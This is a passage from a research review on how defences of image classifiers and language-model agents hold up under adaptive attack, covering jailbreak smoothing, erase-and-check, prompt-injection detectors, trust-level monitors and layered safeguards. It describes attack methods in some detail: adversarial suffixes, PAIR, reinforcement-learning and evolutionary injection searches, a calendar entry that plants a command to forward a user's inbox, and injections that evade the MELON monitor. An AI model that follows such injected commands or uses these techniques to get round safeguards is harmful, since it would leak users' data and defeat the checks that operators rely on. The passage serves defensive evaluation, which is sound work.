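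A suspiciously good result is also a warning sign. The compression defence reportedly kept more than 75% accuracy on handwritten digits when an attacker could change 55 pixels, although earlier work had found that changing 25 can be enough to make people read a different digit. But passing all these checks proves little, as the dummy-class network shows.

### Can AI agents design the attacks?

Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that no automated tool could evaluate defences comprehensively. They meant tools like AutoAttack, which run the same procedure on every defence. A language model that reads a defence's code and writes a new attack for it is also automated, but its attack is specific to that defence.

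*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) measured how well such agents break defences. In July 2025 the strongest combination of agents broke 87% of defences written as teaching exercises and 37% of defences in researchers' original code. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 79% and 30%. The older Claude Sonnet 3.5 broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the real defences, so the exercises are a poor guide to ability on real code.

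*AutoAdvExBench*, a March 2025 preprint by Carlini, Rando and colleagues, describes the test of the same name. The test contains 24 exercises from a Google course and 51 implementations of published defences. The agent gets the code, the perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and must alter the images within that budget. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the originals. This threshold makes scoring objective, but a defence can fall short of its paper's claims and still count as unbroken, as asymmetrical adversarial training might well do at 37% accuracy.

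The preprint also shows where agents got stuck. They worked in four stages, and the best agent at the time, which used Claude Sonnet 3.7, completed them for the following numbers of real defences:

| Stage | Defences, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defended model on an image | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 22 |
| Carry out a working one-step attack | 13 |
| Carry out a working PGD attack | 11 |

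Twenty of the 40 failures happened at the first stage, often because the agent couldn't convert a defence's convoluted image processing into a usable form. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in an obsolete version of the software library TensorFlow. These are mainly programming problems, and agents have become much better programmers since mid-2025, so 37% probably understates what they can do now. The other obstacle was gradient masking. Nine more attempts failed because the agent couldn't make the defence differentiable, and when gradients existed but didn't help the attack, the agent never worked out how to fix them.

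The models' training data may have included published attacks on some of these defences. That seems to have mattered little at the time, because success rates barely improved even when the agents were given the attack paper. The attempts cost only about $0.50 to $4 per defence. *Claudini* (2026) proposes making automated attack research of this kind the minimum test for any new defence.

### Are adaptive tests too open-ended to compare?

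An adaptive test has no fixed procedure and no set stopping point. Its result depends on the attacker's skill and patience, so if two teams test two defences, the defence with the higher accuracy may have faced the weaker attacker. The defence's inventors usually run the test themselves, and they have an incentive to stop early. A fixed test like AutoAttack avoids these problems, which is why leaderboards use it.

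A fixed test can also rank defences in the wrong order. The dummy-class network scores about 15 points above the 44% of Mądry and colleagues' original network under AutoAttack, but about 15 points below that figure under the attack designed for it. The networks differ in more than the defence, so the exact gap means little, but the reversal comes entirely from the choice of attack. Tramèr and colleagues argue that this problem has no general solution, because someone can build a fragile defence that stops any particular attack. They recommend reporting standard attacks only as a check and basing the evaluation on adaptive ones.

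RobustBench's rules keep the ranking reasonably fair, but they exclude detectors and randomised defences, which need adaptive tests most.

In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) concede that many evaluations still lack rigour after a decade of work, even for small ℓp changes. They recommend that researchers who want to advance the science focus on narrow, formally defined problems, where they can measure progress and build on each other's results. Robustness to small ℓp changes is one such problem, because anyone can check a claimed adversarial example by measuring the change and running the model.

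Adaptive results are more comparable than they first appear. Once a trained model is public and its threat model is fixed, every successful attack permanently lowers the best known upper bound on the model's robust accuracy, no matter who found the attack or how long it took. Later testers can start from that bound. It may still be too high if few people have tried to break the defence, so a robust accuracy figure is easier to interpret alongside a record of who attacked the model and how.

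## Do guarantees for language-model defences hold up?

Text has no agreed counterpart to the budget ε, so guarantees for language models limit something other than the size of a change. Some limit how many tokens an attacker may add to a prompt. Others limit the actions open to an AI agent, a language model that can use tools such as email. A few assume that attacks are fragile, but an adaptive attacker will first try to remove that fragility.

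### Voting over altered copies of a prompt

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) adapted randomised smoothing to jailbreaks. Some jailbreaks add an adversarial suffix, a string of gibberish found by gradient search, to a harmful request. Changing 10% of the characters in such a suffix could cut its success rate to below 1%. SmoothLLM therefore makes several copies of each prompt, changes some characters at random in each copy and runs the model on all of them. A separate check labels each response harmful or harmless. SmoothLLM returns a harmless response if most are harmless, and a harmful one otherwise.

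SmoothLLM's guarantee assumes that an attack is k-unstable, meaning that it fails if at least k characters of the suffix change and succeeds otherwise. The chance that the attack fails on a single altered copy of the prompt can then be calculated by counting. Suppose a prompt has 40 characters, the last 20 of which are the suffix, and k is 2. If SmoothLLM changes four randomly chosen characters per copy, at least two of them fall in the suffix, and the attack fails, about 70% of the time.

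Call this chance α, and count any harmless response as a refusal. With an odd number of copies N, the chance that most of them lead to a refusal is

$$\sum_{t=(N+1)/2}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\,\alpha^{t}(1-\alpha)^{N-t}.$$

For 11 copies this gives:

| Refusal chance for one copy | Refusal chance after the vote |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.08 |

Voting makes a refusal more likely if each copy leads to one more than half the time, and less likely otherwise. If the attacker finds a suffix that still works with two characters changed and fails only when three are changed, α in the example drops from 0.7 to 0.3, and the chance of a refusal after the vote drops from 92% to 8%.

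The formula is correct in both cases, but α depends on the attacked prompt. An adaptive attacker searches for prompts with a low α, and the theorem puts no limit on how low it can go. In contrast, the theorem for Gaussian smoothing limits how far an allowed change can lower the winning class's share of the vote.

Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, add a repair step. Their method, DR-Smoothing, alters each copy at random and then turns it back into normal text, for example by correcting the spelling or paraphrasing it. This mirrors the denoisers used for images. Their theorem says that the vote leads to a refusal with a probability of at least 1 − ε (here ε is the allowed chance of failure) if

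$$\alpha \;\ge\; \frac12+\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac1\varepsilon}.$$

The paper calls this bound tight, but for 11 copies and α = 0.7 it guarantees a refusal only 59% of the time, whereas the exact figure is 92%. More importantly, the theorem again assumes a value for α.

Lin and colleagues also try to derive α from q, the fraction of the prompt that the defence alters. They write α(q) ≥ α(0) + Lq and call L a Lipschitz constant. But a Lipschitz constant only limits how fast the refusal rate can change, while this inequality needs the rate to rise by at least Lq. That minimum rise is a further assumption about the attack, and an attacker can look for prompts that violate it.

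### Erasing the text an attacker added

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) offers a guarantee that holds however the attacker finds the added text. Its procedure, erase-and-check, uses a filter model that labels text as harmful or safe. It runs the filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, its last two, and so on up to d tokens. If the filter labels any of these versions harmful, the procedure treats the prompt as harmful.

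When an attacker appends up to d tokens to a harmful request, one of the shortened versions that erase-and-check tests is the original request, so the defence catches the attack whenever its filter would catch the original. Llama 2, used as the filter, caught 92% of the harmful prompts in a standard collection, so the certified accuracy is also 92%. With d set to 20, 97% of safe prompts passed. A smaller filter trained for the task had a certified accuracy of 100% and passed 98% of safe prompts.

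The certified accuracy stays at 92% for any d, but a larger d requires more checks. The number also depends on where the attacker may add text. For a prompt of 30 tokens and d = 20:

- If the attacker can only append text, 21 checks are enough.
- If the attacker can insert one block anywhere, it takes about 400 checks.
- If the attacker can scatter 20 tokens throughout the prompt, it takes more than a billion.

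Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues knew of no attack that scatters tokens in this way. Each additional check also adds a chance of a false alarm. For example, "How do I kill a frozen program?" is harmless, but a filter might flag its first four words when it checks them alone.

This is a real certificate, but it depends on the filter and covers only added text. It doesn't cover the 8% of plain requests that the Llama 2 filter misses, or requests reworded so that no shortened version contains the original.

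### How these guarantees fare under attack

Lin and colleagues tested all three defences on Vicuna-7B, a small open model. The attacks included gibberish suffixes and PAIR, in which a second language model writes and revises fluent prompts. They ran PAIR once against the undefended model and reused the resulting prompts against the defences. They also ran it directly against each defence.

| Defence | Success of gibberish suffixes | Success of reused PAIR prompts | Success of PAIR against the defence | Score on an instruction-following test |
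|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 98% | – | 38.1% |
| SmoothLLM | 8.6% | 52% | 60% | 19.8% |
| Erase-and-check | 0% | 6% | 12% | 19.3% |
| DR-Smoothing | 0% | 20% | 22% | 36.7% |

SmoothLLM assumes that changing a few characters will break an attack. This is fairly accurate for gibberish suffixes, but fluent prompts often still work with a few misspellings. Erase-and-check's certificate does not cover PAIR, which rewrites the whole prompt, but the defence still gave some protection against it. Both defences halved the model's score on ordinary instructions, so the 97% pass rate that Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues measured for erase-and-check on their own safe prompts was a poor guide to this loss.

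DR-Smoothing has the best balance in the table, but its adaptive test was weak. Adaptive PAIR succeeded against it 22% of the time, while AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded 38% of the time with prompts prepared for the undefended model. An attacker who knows the defence can reuse such prompts, so the 22% is well below the worst case.

Voting may even make attacks more successful. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested a SmoothLLM-style vote over four copies of each prompt. On Vicuna, the vote lowered attack success from 76% to 54% on the same 100 prompts. On Llama-2-7b, which refuses far more readily, 100 prompts optimised against the vote succeeded 53% of the time with it and 42% without it. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09), but a plausible explanation is that random misspellings can disrupt the model's refusals as well as the attack. If the model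 then complies with most of the copies, the defence returns a compliant response.

### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

Most language-model defences have no proven guarantee, and the evidence for them is a low attack success rate on a fixed set of prompts. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) tested twelve defences against jailbreaks or prompt injections and showed that such evidence is weak.

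| Approach | Defences | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Extra wording or markers direct the model to the trusted request or away from harmful answers |
| Training | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | The developer trains the model on examples of attacks |
| Filtering | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | A separate detector flags suspicious text |
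| Hidden tests | Data Sentinel, MELON | The system runs a secret check that an injection should disturb |

The four kinds of attacker were a gradient search over tokens, a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write attacks, an evolutionary search in which a language model revises earlier attempts, and people. All four worked by trying an attack, seeing how the defended system responded and improving the attack. Nasr and colleagues chose the attackers they thought most likely to succeed against each defence, so no defence faced all four.

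Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. The next table shows eight set-ups from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent handles simulated email, chat and travel bookings while reading text that may contain injections. All eight use Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model.

| Defence | Success of a fixed attack | Success of the adaptive search | Ordinary tasks completed |
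|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |

The search could make up to 800 queries per scenario, but the median successful attack took only 14 to 46, depending on the defence. PIGuard resisted the search best, but with it the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks. The fixed attack failed completely against both MELON and PIGuard, so it was a poor measure of their robustness.

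The trained defences did no better. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but the adaptive search reached 96%. The reinforcement-learning attacker succeeded in every case tried against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. These defences had learned to resist particular examples, much as networks trained against a one-step image attack learn to resist little else.

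The title of MELON's paper calls it a "provable defense". MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless summarising task. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, MELON attributes the action to an injection. This works only if the injection causes the same action in both runs. With Llama 3.3 70B as the underlying model, the search found injections that caused an action only in the run with the user's request. It succeeded 76% of the time without information about how MELON worked and 95% of the time with it.

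More than 500 people took part in the human test, a competition with prizes worth $20,000. In every scenario, at least one participant succeeded. On the 29 scenarios that both people and the evolutionary search attempted, the search succeeded in 69% and the best single participant in 75%.

Requiring a defence to stop everyone in a large crowd is a demanding test. Fewer than 1% of submissions worked against GPT-5 Mini protected by Spotlighting. That rate might be tolerable for a service that can block an attacker after a few attempts, but it offers little protection if the attacker can practise on a private copy of the system and then plant only the text that worked.

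The underlying model mattered more than most of the defences. The search succeeded against GPT-5 Mini with no defence 75% of the time, compared with 100% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger search budget would eliminate the difference, but they didn't test this. Like the thirteen image defences that Tramèr and colleagues tested, the twelve language-model defences aren't a representative sample.

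### Limiting what a system may do

All of these defences try to keep an attacker's text from influencing the model. An alternative is to accept that it sometimes will and limit the harm. Edoardo Debenedetti and others took this approach in 2025 with CaMeL, which fixes an agent's plan before the agent reads any untrusted text.

Suppose a user asks an agent to look up a meeting time in her calendar and email it to Anna. The plan has three steps: read the calendar, extract the time and email Anna. If a calendar entry contains a hidden command to forward the user's inbox to a stranger, the command does not add that step to the plan. CaMeL also enforces a policy about which data may flow to which tools, and its proof covers the agent's tool calls.

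Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL and similar designs out of their tests because the attack could not succeed in most of their scenarios. They add that these designs suit only some tasks and make agents noticeably less useful. If the user asks the agent to do whatever Anna asks in her latest email, nobody can write the plan before the agent reads it. A fixed plan also doesn't guarantee correct data, so a false time in the calendar entry would still reach Anna.

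Shkolnikov (2026), in *Composable Trust for Language Models*, proves a broader result of this kind. The system gives each input a trust level according to where it came from. From highest to lowest, the levels are the operator's instructions, the user's request, retrieved documents and web pages. A monitor, which is ordinary program code with no language model in it, then applies a few rules:

- Anything derived from several inputs gets the lowest of their trust levels.
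- The task comes from the most trusted instruction present.
- An action goes ahead only if the inputs that control it meet a set trust level.
- Text can't raise its own level, whatever it claims about itself.

In an example with levels numbered from 4 for the operator down to 1 for the web, sending an email might require level 4. The monitor would then block a web page's proposal to send one, because the proposal has level 1. Combining the page with an operator's instruction doesn't help the attacker, because the combination takes the lower of the two levels, which is still 1.

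The proven property is non-interference, which means that no untrusted input can change the task or authorise an action. Shkolnikov checked the rules on all 8,729 combinations of labels up to a certain size and found no violation. A short argument covers larger combinations, since adding an input can never raise the minimum.

The text of the answer has no such guarantee. To protect it, the system uses the model itself to remove commands from untrusted inputs and labels each input with its trust level. On new test cases, this raised the share of injections resisted from 27% to 94%. Shkolnikov then ran adaptive attacks, with 30 scenarios per type of attacker and up to ten attempts. The share resisted fell to 87%, both for an attacker with a reconstructed copy of the defence and for one who saw only the outputs. In one earlier failure, an injection made the system answer a request for a summary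 with a haiku.

None of the 12 adaptive attempts to trigger an action succeeded. That alone would be weak evidence, because it is compatible with a true success rate of up to 22%. The result is convincing because of the proof, which doesn't depend on how clever the attacker's text is.

The guarantee depends on someone labelling the inputs correctly, and on the monitor and the program that carries out actions working as described. If a developer feeds web pages in through the operator's channel, the theorem still holds but gives no protection. The measured drawbacks were modest. The score on 30 ordinary tasks fell from 77% to 73%, and each request took two to four model calls instead of one.

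The larger gap is that the monitor checks the inputs that control an action, not the content the action works on. If the operator tells the system to email a summary of a web page, an injection can't make it send a second email, but it may distort the summary. People may also act on a distorted answer. When a user jailbreaks a chatbot to obtain dangerous instructions, the text itself is harmful, so a monitor has no action to block.

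### Training that withstood adaptive attacks

Some trained defences have done much better under adaptive attack than those in the 2025 study. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) hardens agents against prompt injection by training them on attacks that another model discovered. It shows that the most successful attacker isn't necessarily the best one to train against.

Two existing methods, PISmith and RL-Hammer, use reinforcement learning to find prompt injections. Against a small open model, Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded 69% of the time during training and RL-Hammer 33%. But the strongest of three unseen attacks still succeeded 47.5% of the time against the agent trained on PISmith's attacks, compared with 27.5% after training on RL-Hammer's. He et al. attribute this partly to the attacking model rewording the same trick once it finds one that works. Training on thousands of versions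 of one trick may teach the agent to resist only that trick.

PIPETTE instead breaks successful attacks into reusable components and gives the attacking model an extra reward for attacks that the known components can't account for. The agent then trains on the results. It also has to finish the user's task, so it can't just learn to stop whenever a document looks suspicious. The training therefore assigns credit to individual tokens, discouraging those that follow the injection and encouraging those that serve the user.

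On AgentDojo, adaptive attacks succeeded between 0% and 10% of the time across three models trained this way, and the agents completed nearly as many ordinary tasks as before. The attackers knew the defence and could query the agent repeatedly. One attack was a genetic search similar to the evolutionary search that Nasr and colleagues used. Such searches can take hundreds of runs per task. These results are much stronger evidence of robustness than a low success rate for fixed attacks. But the developers ran the tests themselves and used automated attacks without gradients, whereas people were the most successful attackers in the 2025 study.

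How to interpret these figures depends heavily on the attacker's budget. Shkolnikov's 87% comes from a budget of ten attempts. In the study by Nasr and colleagues, the median successful attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro took 13 queries even without a defence, so a limit of ten would have excluded more than half of the successful attacks. The two studies use different tasks and models, but ten attempts is clearly a small budget.

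### Do layers of partial defences help?

Nasr and colleagues broke every detector they tested but still consider detectors useful as one part of a larger defence, because they stop unsophisticated attacks and are easy to install. Many practitioners stack several safeguards, hoping that one will catch what another misses.

How much this helps depends on whether the safeguards fail on the same inputs. If two layers admit attacks at rates p₁ and p₂, the share that gets past both is

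$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)},$$

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. Two layers that each admit 20% of attacks let 4% through if their failures are independent, 12% if ρ is 0.5, and 20% if they always fail together.

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured this for seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, using 100 harmful requests and repeating each attack three times. The safeguards were a guard model (a separate language model that judges prompts and responses), two filters on the wording of prompts, two detectors that read Vicuna's internal values, a prompt that encourages refusals, and the SmoothLLM-style vote.

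The correlations between pairs of safeguards, excluding the guard model, ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Two separate runs of the same attack on the model with no safeguards had a similar correlation of 0.62. Some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others, and this accounted for about 71% of the correlation between safeguards. The safeguards' failures were therefore far from independent, but the study found no evidence that particular pairs shared a specific weakness.

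Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked the complete stack.

| Safeguards | Attack success | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 8% |
| Guard model alone | 3% | 26% |
| The other six together | 57% | 82% |
| All seven | 2% | 83% |

Together, the six weaker layers let through fewer attacks than the best of them alone, which let through 65%. Based on their individual results, the combination should have let through 47%, but it achieved less than half of the expected improvement. Adding all six to the guard model made no measurable difference to security, while the share of harmless requests refused rose from 26% to 83%. The stack refused 23 of 100 harmless requests that every layer had let through when tested alone, because some layers alter the prompt or response that other layers then examine.

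The guard model's 3% also depended on the attack. The first attack recombined stock sentences around the request and tried a median of 720 candidates per request. A second attack used a language model to reword the request itself and tried only 24 candidates. It was far weaker than the first against the other six safeguards, but it got past the guard model 19% of the time. A developer who tested only the first attack would have greatly overestimated the guard model, which was the most valuable layer.

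These results come from small, older models and single-prompt jailbreaks. Four of the seven safeguards also rarely intervened, letting the unprotected model's answer through at least 96% of the time on a shared set of 800 attack prompts. The study therefore provides little evidence about combining several strong layers.

Layers are more dependably independent when they examine different things. In Shkolnikov's system, some injections got past the layer that strips commands out of text, but this did not help them get past the monitor, which checks only where each input came from.
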